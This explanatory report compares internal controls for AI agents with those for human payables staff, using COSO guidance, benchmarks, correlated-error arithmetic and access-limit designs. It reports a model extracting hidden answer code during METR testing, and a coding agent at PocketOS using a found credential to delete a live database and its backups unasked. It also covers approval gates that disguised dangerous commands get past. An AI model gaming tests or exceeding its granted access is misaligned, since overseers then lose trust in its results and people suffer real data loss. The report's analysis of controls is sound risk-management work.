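# Internal control design for AI agent workers compared with human staff

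## What internal controls do, and what they assume about the people they check

Internal controls are the procedures an organisation uses to prevent, detect or correct errors and unauthorised acts. Examples include requiring a second signature on a large payment, comparing a company's cash records with its bank statement each month, and using a password to keep sales staff out of the payroll file. Companies, charities and government agencies rely on these controls to keep their accounts accurate and their conduct lawful.

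Most of these procedures date from a time when people did the work. Organisations now give some of it to AI agents. An agent is a software system, built on a language model, that plans steps and acts through tools such as an accounting system or an email account, with limited supervision. It can read an invoice, compare it with the order and prepare the payment. It can also repeat one mistake across thousands of invoices, which no single clerk could do in the same time. How far the existing controls still work depends on what they assume about the worker.

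The standard reference on internal control is *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting, finance and internal audit associations. The accounting firm Deloitte, in *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, describes it as the framework that organisations most commonly use to evaluate controls over financial reporting. The framework defines internal control as a process that a board, managers and other staff carry out to gain "reasonable assurance", but not certainty, of meeting their objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. The definition centres on people, so manuals, systems and forms count only through what staff do with them.

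The framework has five components and seventeen principles that describe them in more detail. The control environment consists of the standards, reporting lines and accountability that the board and senior managers set. Risk assessment means working out what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives. Control activities are checks such as approvals and reconciliations. Information and communication means getting the right facts to the people who need them, and monitoring means testing whether the whole system still works.

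Control activities and monitoring can look alike. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) illustrates the difference with an example in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the "Green Book". Staff who reconcile an inventory and investigate each discrepancy are performing a control activity. A manager who later inspects the reconciliation records and looks for trends in the discrepancies is monitoring that control activity.

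### The basic controls

A preventive control acts before an error takes effect, and a detective control finds the error afterwards so that someone can correct it. GAO treats timing as the main difference between them, and the same check can often serve as either. For example, checking supplier names against a list of barred companies is preventive if it happens before payment and detective if it happens a month later. A detective control's value depends on how quickly someone acts on what it finds. In its 2025 revision, GAO tells agencies to prioritize preventive controls where they can.

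Segregation of duties is the rule that no single party may request, approve, carry out and record the same transaction. NJCPA's *Why Segregation of Duties is Essential for Internal Control* (2024) divides purchasing so that the person who starts an order does not approve it, the person who approves it does not start the payment, and the person who starts the payment does not hold the cheques. This gives a second person the chance to notice an honest mistake. It also makes theft harder because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, as Columbia University's *Learn about Internal Controls Best Practices* points out. If an office is too small to divide the work, a supervisor reviews it in detail instead.

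In a management review, a responsible person examines results and follows up on anything that looks wrong. That person usually compares totals with a budget or with last year's, and so never sees most of the individual transactions. In sampling, by contrast, a reviewer picks some finished items, checks each one thoroughly, and infers how good the rest are likely to be.

### One invoice, from order to payment

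An invented example of a payables department, the part of a company that pays its suppliers, shows how these controls fit together. The department handles 10,000 invoices a month, or 500 on each of 20 working days. Ten clerks can each process 50 a day, or one agent can process all 500.

Suppose the company orders 40 office chairs at $120 each. The supplier sends an invoice for $4,800, but only 38 chairs have arrived.

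1. **Order.** The office manager requests the chairs and somebody else approves the purchase order. The control is segregation of duties, and it operates before payables is involved at all.
2. **Receipt.** The invoice arrives by email and a clerk enters the supplier, invoice number, date, amount and order number. Data validation rejects an entry with a missing field or an impossible date. The system also refuses an invoice number that the same supplier has already used, which guards against paying twice.
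3. **Matching.** The clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and with the warehouse's record of what arrived. Accountants call this a three-way match. Once the figures are in the system it can run as a deterministic check, a fixed rule that always gives the same answer on the same input. Here it fails, because 38 chairs cost $4,560 and the supplier has billed $240 too much. The clerk holds the invoice and asks for a corrected one.
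4. **Coding.** The clerk assigns the corrected invoice to an account and a tax treatment. This takes some judgment, and no fixed rule catches every wrong choice. The main protection is the budget holder's look at the coding in the next step, and after that the month-end review.
5. **Approval.** The manager whose budget will bear the cost approves the invoice, within a spending limit. The control is authorisation, and a larger or riskier payment may need a second approver.
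6. **Payment.** A member of the treasury team, who neither entered nor approved the invoice, releases the money. This is segregation of duties again.
7. **Afterwards.** Someone outside payables reconciles the bank statement with the ledger. A manager compares the month's furniture spending with the budget, and a reviewer pulls a sample of paid invoices and checks them against the documents. These controls are detective.

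When the agent replaces the ten clerks, it takes over receipt, matching and coding. People still approve the invoice and release the money. A company could be tempted to give the agent those steps too, since much of the time saving lies there. The accounting firm KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) uses a three-way match as its example of a task for one agent. It then describes a larger workflow in which a coordinating agent assigns other agents to do the matching, research discrepancies and write to suppliers, then sends the result on for final approval. KPMG warns that such a workflow can merge roles that used to be separate into a single process.

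### What the controls take for granted about staff

COSO and GAO write their standards as requirements for management, so readers have to infer the assumptions about staff from how the controls work. Four of these assumptions matter most for AI agents.

Sampling and review work best when one person's mistakes are mostly separate from another's. Suppose one invoice in ten carries a delivery charge, and one clerk has misread the rule for taxing it. On the illustrative figures, that clerk gets 5 invoices wrong a day, or 100 a month. A manager can spot the difference by comparing them with the work of the other nine clerks, who apply the rule correctly. An agent with the same misreading gets 50 wrong a day, or 1,000 a month. It treats every delivery charge the same way, and the manager has no other treatment in the department to compare it with.

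Ten clerks can also make the same mistake, for example if they all learned a rule incorrectly from one trainer or their supervisor circulated a wrong instruction. Errors in many items that come from one cause can be called shared-cause errors, and comparing the clerks with each other does not reveal them. But people also make unrelated errors, as when one clerk types a wrong digit and another overlooks a credit note.

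Human work is also slow enough for someone to notice it going wrong. A clerk who spends just under ten minutes on each invoice processes about fifty in an eight-hour day, so a weekly review can catch a confused clerk after at most 250 invoices. A monthly review is acceptable for the same reason. But someone still has to follow up on errors. COSO gives the example of a supervisor who is responsible for investigating exceptions but forgets to, or doesn't pursue one far enough to correct it. An error can then continue for months, even at human speed. An agent's pace depends on the supply of invoices and any limit the company sets, so before anyone checks the first results, it may have processed a backlog that would take a clerk weeks.

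Internal controls assume that people get tired and that they have doubts. People grow careless or distracted, or take on too many tasks, and COSO lists all of these among the reasons well-designed controls break down, so designers have a second person check the first person's work. But people also hesitate. A clerk who sees a familiar supplier ask for payment into a new bank account may stop and telephone, even if no procedure tells her to. Written controls cannot list every odd case, and they depend on this habit more than the people who write them usually admit. The habit is unreliable, because a clerk with a queue to clear may let the invoice through, and a temporary worker may not know that anything is odd. COSO notes that staff covering for colleagues who are sick or on holiday may perform controls incorrectly.

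Finally, staff have something to lose. One of the framework's seventeen principles is that the organisation holds individuals accountable for their part in internal control, and GAO observes that controls which make detection and prosecution more likely can deter fraud. Both bodies acknowledge that deterrence has limits. COSO notes that two or more people can get around any system by colluding, and managers can do so by overriding the controls. GAO lists pressure on the employee, the opportunity to act, and the ability to rationalise the act as fraud risk factors. Sanctions also do nothing about errors that workers don't know they are making, as when a clerk follows a wrong instruction in good faith.

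None of the four assumptions holds fully for people, but internal controls can still provide reasonable assurance because the failures are partial and tend to occur at different times and places. This is harder with agents because several of the assumptions can fail together. For example, an agent can quickly apply one misreading to every relevant invoice, without the hesitation that might have led a person to ask.

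### A person, a rule-based program and an agent

Companies gave clerical work to software long before agents existed, and that software breaks some of the same assumptions. A program with the wrong tax rate in its table applies it to every invoice. Organisations learned to manage this, and COSO published guidance on one form of it, robotic process automation, in which software "bots" imitate a person's clicks and keystrokes to do repetitive tasks. A bot follows the logic its programmer gave it, so if it handles an invoice correctly in a test, it will handle identical invoices correctly until somebody changes the program or the systems around it. Careful testing and strict control over changes therefore address much of the risk.

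COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (23 February 2026) builds on that earlier work and explains where generative AI differs. Generative AI covers systems that produce new text, images or code, and COSO counts agents among them. Rule-based bots follow static logic, whereas generative AI reasons probabilistically, can adapt, and affects judgments and decisions as well as routine tasks. Agents therefore have the reach of other software but can be unpredictable in some of the ways people are.

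| | Clerk | Rule-based software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same invoice twice | Usually the same treatment | Always the same treatment | Usually the same treatment, but it can differ |
| An unfamiliar invoice | May stop and ask | Rejects it, or applies the rule regardless | Interprets it, and can be confidently wrong |
| Reach of one misunderstanding | Relevant invoices among that clerk's 50 a day | Every invoice that the rule covers | Relevant invoices among all 500 a day |
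| What alters its behaviour | Training, instructions, fatigue | A change to the program or its settings | A new model version, instructions, settings or data |
| Effect of sanctions | Some deterrence | None | None; a named person has to answer for it |

The table simplifies the comparison. A company can instruct an agent to pass doubtful invoices to a person, and many agents will do so, but only when they notice that an invoice is doubtful. In older advice, GAO says that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less susceptible to human error. That is a sound reason to trust a fixed matching rule, but it does not apply to an agent that matches documents by interpreting them, since the agent makes errors of its own.

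COSO lists five characteristics of generative AI that should shape the controls. Its outputs are probabilistic, so staff should treat an agent's statement that an invoice matches as a claim that needs checking. It is dynamic, because the model, its instructions and its data sources can all change often, sometimes through a supplier's update that the company did not request. It scales easily, which can also multiply errors. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a procurement team used generative AI to extract discount terms from supplier contracts, and the tool misread the wording of a new template as "no discount". The remedy was to flag new templates automatically and test extraction accuracy every quarter. Generative AI also has a low barrier to entry, so a payables clerk could run invoices through an unapproved tool. Finally, generative AI can help govern other generative AI, for instance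 by comparing the outputs of independent models.

*COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026) reports that COSO applies the five existing components of its internal control framework to generative AI. The guidance sorts uses into eight types of capability, from extracting data to carrying out whole workflows, and suggests controls for each. COSO's example of one type, automated transaction processing, is matching supplier invoices to purchase orders. Every AI tool gets a named owner with the authority to change it and responsibility for its results, which restores some of the accountability that an agent cannot bear. People who can configure the tool should not review its output. COSO also advises asking whether generative AI is the right choice, because simpler automation is sometimes more reliable. In the payables department, that is a reason to have the agent read untidy PDFs and leave the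 arithmetic of the match to a fixed rule.

The guidance rests on professional judgment and illustrative cases, so it lists what to control without showing how well each control works. One case suggests that older controls keep some of their value. An accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses from past invoice patterns, and the system missed a supplier's switch from monthly to quarterly billing. An ordinary month-end comparison of expected and actual figures caught the omission, but late enough to prolong the closing of the books and contribute to an adjustment the following month. Deloitte concludes that continuous monitoring must replace assurance at a single point in time.

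Segregation of duties looks harder to carry over to AI agents. An organisation can formally satisfy the rule by having one agent prepare payments and another approve them, with separate user accounts. KPMG objects that a team of people brings diverse perspectives, which act as natural checks, while a single flaw in a model that several agents share can affect all of them at once. Two agents on the same model can both accept a wrong invoice with no contact between them because they read it the same way, whereas two clerks would have to conspire before both knowingly passed a false one. Using different models for the two jobs should reduce that risk, but how much depends on how far the models' errors differ.

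## Measuring how often agents err and how their errors cluster

An error profile is a record of which mistakes a worker makes, how often, from what causes and at what cost. A company needs one for an agent before it chooses controls, because a control that catches wrong amounts won't catch wrong accounts. It also needs one for its clerks, so that it can compare the agent's figures with theirs. Published tests suggest where errors are likely, but they use other companies' documents and rules, so the company has to measure errors on its own invoices.

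### Building the profile

The payables department can start by testing the agent on invoices its clerks have already processed. It gives the agent the documents and rules that the clerks had when each invoice arrived, and lets it work in a copy of the accounting system that can't send anything to suppliers or the bank. The copy must leave out the clerks' finished entries, since an agent may look for the answer instead of working it out. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. After this test, the agent can process new invoices beside the clerks for a few weeks, still without posting anything, so that the profile covers suppliers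 and rules too recent to appear in the old files.

The company also has to define an error, and the definition can greatly change the result. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in the notes of three AI scribes, which are programs that write up medical consultations. The share of notes with a flagged error went from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. For invoices, a workable definition covers a wrong supplier, amount, account or tax treatment, an invoice that went through but should have been held, and a sound invoice that the agent held for no reason. The company should write down its definition before anyone sees results.

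A clerk's old entry may be wrong. If the agent chose the same wrong account, a simple comparison would show a match, so an experienced person has to work out the answers afresh. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) checked part of the answer key this way for *APEX-Accounting*, a test of AI models on month-end bookkeeping. Independent experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch and differed from the key on 3 of 276 points, all in one task. This check tested the answer key and doesn't show how often a busy clerk errs.

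Graders should not know whether a clerk or the agent made an entry, since their expectations could affect their grading. Two people should grade some of the same entries, so that the company can see how far the result depends on the grader. Raw agreement is a poor guide because most entries are correct, so graders would often agree by chance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail 5, and split on the other 10. They agree on 90%, but two graders who each passed 90% of items at random would agree on 82%. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only about 0.44 in this example.

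A language model can do some of the grading, but its mistakes matter more as the agent gets better. The model that graded APEX-Accounting agreed with the majority of three experts on 97.1% of points. But it rejected 21 of the 820 points that the experts accepted, and at that rate it would flag about 25 of every 1,000 correct entries. An agent with 10 real errors in 1,000 entries would appear to have more than three times as many, unless a person checked the flagged entries.

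Testers should run each case several times in separate sessions, because an agent can treat the same invoice differently each time. The last step is to sort the errors by cause and cost. The figures below are invented and assume a test on 1,000 past invoices, each run five times.

| Error (illustrative) | Clerks, per 1,000 | Agent, average per 1,000 | Same error on all five runs? | Cost of each |
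|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit in an amount | 6 | 1 | No | $30 |
| Wrong account | 10 | 15 | Usually | $20 |
| Reissued invoice paid twice | 1 | 2 | Yes | $900 |

The clerks make 17 errors and the agent makes 18, but the clerks' errors cost $1,280 and the agent's cost $2,130, mainly because the agent makes one more double payment. A single error rate would not show this difference in cost. One extra double payment in 1,000 invoices could easily be chance, so rare, expensive errors need a larger test than common, cheap ones.

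### What tests of agents and people have found

APEX-Accounting comes closer to payables work than most published tests. It has 160 tasks at ten invented companies, such as reconciling two records or posting suppliers' bills, and accounting experts wrote each task and its marking criteria. The best of nine models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average, but it got a whole task right in only 9.5% of single runs. These rates understate how well models do ordinary bookkeeping, because models scored consistently high on the original pool of 599 tasks and the team kept only the hardest ones. The team also removed tasks in which the right response was to ask for clarification, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent would stop to question an unusual invoice, as a careful clerk might.

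Other tests give very different figures. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tried 19 general-purpose models on 101 workflows, and the best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In *MADP* (2026), a study of AI document processing, accuracy was 85% with full automation and 98.5% when people checked 15% of the documents. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested agents in eleven professional fields, and the best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that only one model scored above zero in finance, where agents had to find information among thousands of files. The tests differ so much in task length and marking that a buyer can't rank products by comparing scores from different tests.

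Agents sometimes do better than people. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared three people with AI agents on 30 questions about figures in a large collection of documents. When given the right pages, the people took about four times as long as the average agent and were about 28% less accurate under the strictest marking, which allowed no numerical error. Having to search the full set of PDFs lowered average accuracy by 16.5 points for the people and 21.1 for the agents. The sample is small, and looking up a figure involves less judgment than coding an invoice.

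The time allowed can also change whether agents or human experts score higher. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites RE-Bench, which compared the two on long tasks. Agents scored four times as high as the experts with a two-hour limit, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with a 32-hour limit.

None of these comparisons gives an error rate for clerks who key invoices or maintain spreadsheets. *MADP* puts manual processing at 23 full-time staff and 120 seconds a document, compared with seven staff and 18 seconds for AI with human checks, but it reports no measured human error rate to compare with the 85%. A company therefore needs figures from its own clerks to judge whether an agent is more or less accurate than a payables clerk.

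The kind of error matters to a control designer at least as much as the error rate. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) examined 4,248 attempts by AI models to record crypto-asset transactions. The models used a wrong account in 2,328 attempts and a wrong amount in only 198. Most of the faulty attempts had the right number of lines but substituted one account for another. Such an entry can have the correct total, so a three-way match would pass it.

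Better models don't necessarily fix this. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had 20 agents build financial spreadsheets and sorted their failures by cause. Among the 12 strongest agents, misread instructions and poor professional judgment accounted for 85% of faulty attempts, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet for 13%. For the other eight agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer construction errors, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. Benchek and colleagues found a similar pattern in 74 failures by their three best models. None involved the use of a tool, and most were failures of reasoning. In one, Claude Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 of restricted money.

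### Errors that build up over a long run

Most of these tests cover one task at a time. APEX-Accounting shows each company at a single month-end, so errors cannot carry over into the next month. AccountingBench, which the research company Penrose published in 2025, used a year of records from a real software company to compare how AI models and a human accountant closed the books. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* presents the result as a failure for the models. Those models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. The design is still worth copying, because a company that tests its agent on separate invoices will not see what happens when March's opening balances contain February's mistakes.

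*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how this happens within a single run. An agent makes a small mistake early on, such as leaving out a filter or picking the wrong column, and saves the result. Later steps reuse it as if it were correct, so the final output is internally consistent but wrong. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents' running notes on people's shared expenses. The agents most often left transactions out, but they also entered some twice and invented others, including one for a sandwich nobody had mentioned.

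*Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles 20,000 invoice lines with purchase orders. Such a run needs item-by-item marking, because if the final ledger is wrong, one overall score can't show whether the agent miscalculated an adjustment, dropped one invoice, or slipped by a line and matched every later invoice to the wrong record. The agent may not notice the error itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test that placed agents in 2,250 desktop sessions where something had already gone wrong, and the agents recognised the error in at most 44% of them.

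### Half the time or every time

An agent that can do a task may not do it reliably. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that in many settings consistency over repeated trials matters most. They also note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a request, so some repeat runs should vary details that ought to make no difference.

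APEX-Accounting ran each task eight times, and the results show how much a single run can hide. Claude Fable 5 got 9.5% of tasks fully right on an average attempt, 20.1% at least once in eight attempts, and only 1.9% in all eight. If every attempt at every task had independently had a 9.5% chance of success, the model would have succeeded at least once on about 55% of tasks, and almost never eight times running. If it had behaved identically each time, all three figures would have been 9.5%. The real results fall between these cases. The model failed most tasks on every attempt, and it usually failed at least once on the tasks it could do. Repeated testing can expose consistent failures before the agent starts work, but an erratic failure can pass a test and appear later.

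METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* relates an agent's reliability to how long its tasks take people. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, runs each agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

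METR's November 2026 update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account that relies partly on other reporting, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This may imply little about reliable work. Suppose that the week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, meaning that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, and that its odds of success (its successes for each failure) halve whenever a task doubles in length. Its odds are then 4 to 1 at ten hours, which makes ten hours its 80% horizon, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. The halving rate is invented, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very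 short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

METR's software tasks are also tidier than most office work, as METR itself warns. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing one type of code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. OpenAI's tasks and scoring differ from METR's, so the gap between the two sets of figures doesn't measure the overstatement exactly.

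For payables, an agent's failure rate on short tasks matters much more than the length of its time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a month's invoices are a ten-minute task done 10,000 times, and an agent that is 99% reliable on that task would get about 100 invoices wrong a month. Long time horizons are more informative for closing the month's books, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

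### Errors across many invoices

Two workers with the same error rate can expose a company to very different losses if one worker's errors arrive together. An agent's errors can cluster in two ways. Shared-cause errors occur when a single cause produces errors in many items. Shared misses occur when the checker tends to pass the same errors that the worker makes. A company can have either problem without the other, so it has to measure them separately.

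Shared-cause errors have five main sources:

- The model may bring a habit to every item. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* found that one model sometimes preferred its general knowledge to what the user had told it. A payables agent with that habit might apply the usual tax treatment where the company has a special one.
- Instructions may be wrong, or the agent may misread them. Some agents in *MBABench-2.0* paid staff a full month's salary twice a month because they misunderstood the pay schedule.
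- A data source may contain a mistake. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) asked ten agents about old US government accounts in which one printed subtotal didn't match its own rows. Of 30 attempts at that question, 17 were correct and 8 gave the same wrong answer, which came from the misprint.
- A tool may fail in the same way each time. For example, a document reader that loses minus signs would turn every credit note into a bill.
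- An update to any of these may introduce an error that begins on a particular day and affects everything after it.

The example of the misread tax rule shows how clustering affects risk. Suppose a new rule affects 1,000 of the department's invoices a month, and either ten clerks handle 100 each or one agent handles them all. The agent and each of the clerks have a 10% chance of misreading the rule. Any worker who misreads it gets every affected invoice they handle wrong.

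On average, 10% of the affected invoices are wrong in either case. But with ten clerks, at least half are wrong only if five or more clerks misread the rule. If they err independently, the chance of that is about 0.16% (the sum of the binomial probabilities for five to ten misreadings), or once in roughly 600 new rules. With one agent, the chance is 10%, or once in ten new rules.

The agent also has the advantage of getting every affected invoice right 90% of the time, whereas ten independent clerks all read the rule correctly only 35% of the time. Its misreading is also easier to find, since a reviewer can catch it by checking any affected invoice. If one clerk in ten has misread the rule, a reviewer who checks an affected invoice at random will catch the error only one time in ten.

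Clerks' errors are rarely independent, because clerks share trainers and supervisors. Suppose that for one new rule in five, all ten clerks rely on a supervisor's explanation, which is wrong 10% of the time, and that they read the other rules separately. Each clerk's chance of error is still 10%, but the correlation between any two clerks' errors, written ρ, is now 0.2. A correlation of 0 would mean that they err independently, and 1 that they always err together.

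The design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, is the factor by which correlation reduces the information in n observations or opinions. Dividing by it gives the number of independent clerks that would produce the same amount of variation:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten clerks with ρ = 0.2, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6. Hiring more clerks would not help much, because at this correlation the effective number stays below 5 however many there are.

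| Illustrative results for one new rule | Ten independent clerks | Ten clerks, ρ = 0.2 | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of affected invoices wrong | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that none are wrong | 35% | 46% | 90% |
| Chance that at least half are wrong | 0.16% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Effective number of workers | 10 | 3.6 | 1 |

Even modest shared training makes a bad month about 13 times as likely as it would be if clerks erred independently, so a comparison that assumes independence exaggerates the agent's disadvantage. The effective number describes how widely results vary around the average, but it doesn't give the chance of a disaster by itself, because that also depends on how the errors come to be linked. A real agent may misread most of the affected invoices but not all of them, which is another reason to run each case several times.

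### Errors that the checker shares

Shared errors need a separate test because an error profile of the agent alone can't reveal them. Different models can make the same mistake. On the easiest task in *MBABench* (2026), an earlier version of the spreadsheet test, all four working agents included an increase in unpaid customer bills but left out the decrease that offset it. Benchek and colleagues also found tasks on which models from two companies gave the same wrong answer.

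Suppose the agent gets 200 of the month's 10,000 invoices wrong, and a second AI system catches 90% of errors in general. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's errors, 20 errors go undetected. But if 100 of the 200 come from a rule that both systems misread, the checker misses all of those and 10 of the others, so 110 go undetected. The company could not have predicted this from the checker's general catch rate. It can test for this by giving the checker the wrong entries from the agent's own profile, mixed with correct ones, and counting how many errors it catches for each cause.

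## Limiting what an agent can do alone and how fast

Once a company knows which mistakes to expect from an agent, it has to decide what the agent may do without anyone else's approval and how much work it may release before somebody looks at the results.

### Treating the agent as an employee or as software

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argued in 2026 that companies should adapt the controls they already use for employees to AI agents. Under their proposal, the company defines the agent's authority and backs its written instructions with permissions, approval gates, monitoring and logs. It also tests the agent periodically, under realistic and hostile conditions, to check that it stays within its restrictions. If the agent exceeds its authority, the company can cut its permissions, reconfigure or retrain it, suspend it, or retire it. The consultancy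 Bain recommends giving each agent its own identity, credentials and job description, and JD Supra's *When AI Agents Misbehave* likens deploying an agent to hiring an employee with signing authority.

Other lawyers start from the software. Medeiros, Roosa and Tang (2026), in *How to approach governance of AI agents*, complain that companies tend to add governance as a patch after they have built the system. Medeiros and colleagues would first settle questions such as what the system may and may not do, what data it acts on, and how the system itself enforces the answers. GRC Report, a trade publication on risk and compliance, classes an agent built on a vendor's model as third-party software, so it belongs in the vendor risk programme, with due diligence, contract terms and continued monitoring. On this view, listing agents as employees on an organisation chart only confuses the question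 of who is responsible.

The comparison with employees is most useful for distinguishing access from authority. A clerk's login may let her change a supplier's bank details, even though she has no authority to do so without phoning the supplier. Companies accept this gap because the clerk knows the rule and could lose her job for breaking it. An agent may use any access it has, so the company needs to limit its access to what it is authorized to do. The comparison misleads if managers expect discipline to work on agents as it does on staff, because suspending an agent contains the damage but has no deterrent effect.

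Advocates of the software approach are right to insist on enforcement, but settings and tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A vendor's contract won't specify which account a roof repair belongs in, and an agent that passed every test may still mishandle an unusual invoice next week. Someone has to supervise the work day to day, much as they would a clerk's. The two camps are closer than they sound, since Chandrasekhar and colleagues also want technical safeguards. A company can decide an agent's authority as it would a new employee's and use software controls to enforce it.

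Written instructions alone are a weak form of enforcement. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three recent models to require explicit approval before any dangerous computer operation, then had each model rule on 150 cases five times. Together the models let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request, so a company with a person ready to answer should do better. The models were also inconsistent, with all five rulings on the same case agreeing only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

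### Separating duties when the workers are agents

Segregation of duties carries over easily if an agent takes just one role, such as coding invoices, and people keep the others. It is harder to maintain when agents hold two of the roles. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, people can't approve their own requests, but agents can by routing them through each other.

Suppose one agent codes invoices and a second approves them. If both use the same credentials, either can do the other's job, and the log cannot show which of them acted. If both follow the same instructions, a wrong rule will pass both stages. If one coordinating agent or one administrator directs both, that controller can make the second accept whatever the first produces. In each case, the second agent is not an independent check. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, warns in CFO Upside's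 *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that several agents don't necessarily provide independent oversight if they share permissions or vulnerabilities. Even with separate accounts, both agents may miss the same errors.

Each agent therefore needs its own identity, with short-lived credentials that cover only its role. Wiley Connect's *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use* points to US government projects on standards for agents' identity and authorisation, but a company can apply the principle without waiting for those standards.

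An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows how much damage an agent can do with one poorly secured credential. On 24 April 2026, the company's coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. According to the founder's account in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent found an access token, which works like a password, stored elsewhere in the system and used it to delete data without asking anyone. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Some rental firms then could not find records for customers arriving to collect cars.

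Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the token was long-lived, covered the whole account and was stored on a developer's machine. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the loss, whatever the agent's instructions. The agent later wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken, which drew much of the press attention. But a model's explanation of its own conduct is just more generated text, so the token's scope is firmer evidence of what went wrong.

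Approval also has to be outside the agent's control. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that finance chiefs are tying each authorisation to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent can't alter a payment after someone has approved it. In the payables department, the manager approves a payment of $4,560 to the chair supplier's existing bank account for one invoice. The payment system stores those details and compares them with the instruction when treasury releases the money. If the agent has changed the account number because of a fraudulent email, the details won't match and the payment will fail. The approval should work only once, or the agent could use it to pay the same invoice again.

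The department might set the agent's authority as follows.

| Action (illustrative) | What the agent may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Enter and code an invoice | Do it alone, in batches | The accounting system stops accepting entries when the batch is full |
| Approve an invoice | Nothing | The approval screen rejects the agent's account |
| Add a supplier or change bank details | Propose the change | Only a staff account can save it, after a telephone call |
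| Release a payment | Prepare the request | The bank accepts instructions only from treasury staff |
| Change its own instructions or tools | Nothing | The files sit where the agent's account cannot write |

The last row matters for people as well. An employee who could both edit the agent's instructions and approve its results could have it charge his own purchases to another department, then approve the charges. Both COSO and Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino who spoke to CFO Upside, advise companies to give the two jobs to different people. This is hard in a small team. Garner Health, which has nearly 750 employees, has four people in accounting and three in financial planning, and its finance chief says that Claude generates nearly everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close. With so few people, the one who best understands the agent's instructions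 is also the obvious person to check its work. A small company may have to borrow an approver from outside finance.

### A test of enforced separation

Jing also built a system in which software enforces the separation, and measured its benefits and drawbacks. The system has four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a gate applies fixed rules to allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person. If the person does not respond, the action is refused. An executor carries out only approved actions, after checking each approval again, and an auditor reviews the record on a schedule. The agent cannot alter the gate, its rules or the record. It can submit an action as a structured form, with a named operation and exact file locations, so that the gate does not have to interpret a free-form command.

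The test had 313 cases, ranging from ordinary file work to forged approvals. The core 117 were disguised dangerous commands, such as a forbidden deletion that refers to the file by an unusual path. Jing ran them against successively stronger versions of the system. The strongest added a sandbox, in which the operating system limits which files a program can change.

| Version tested | Disguised dangerous commands that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
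|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate with fixed rules on the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles, with approvals tied to exact file contents | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

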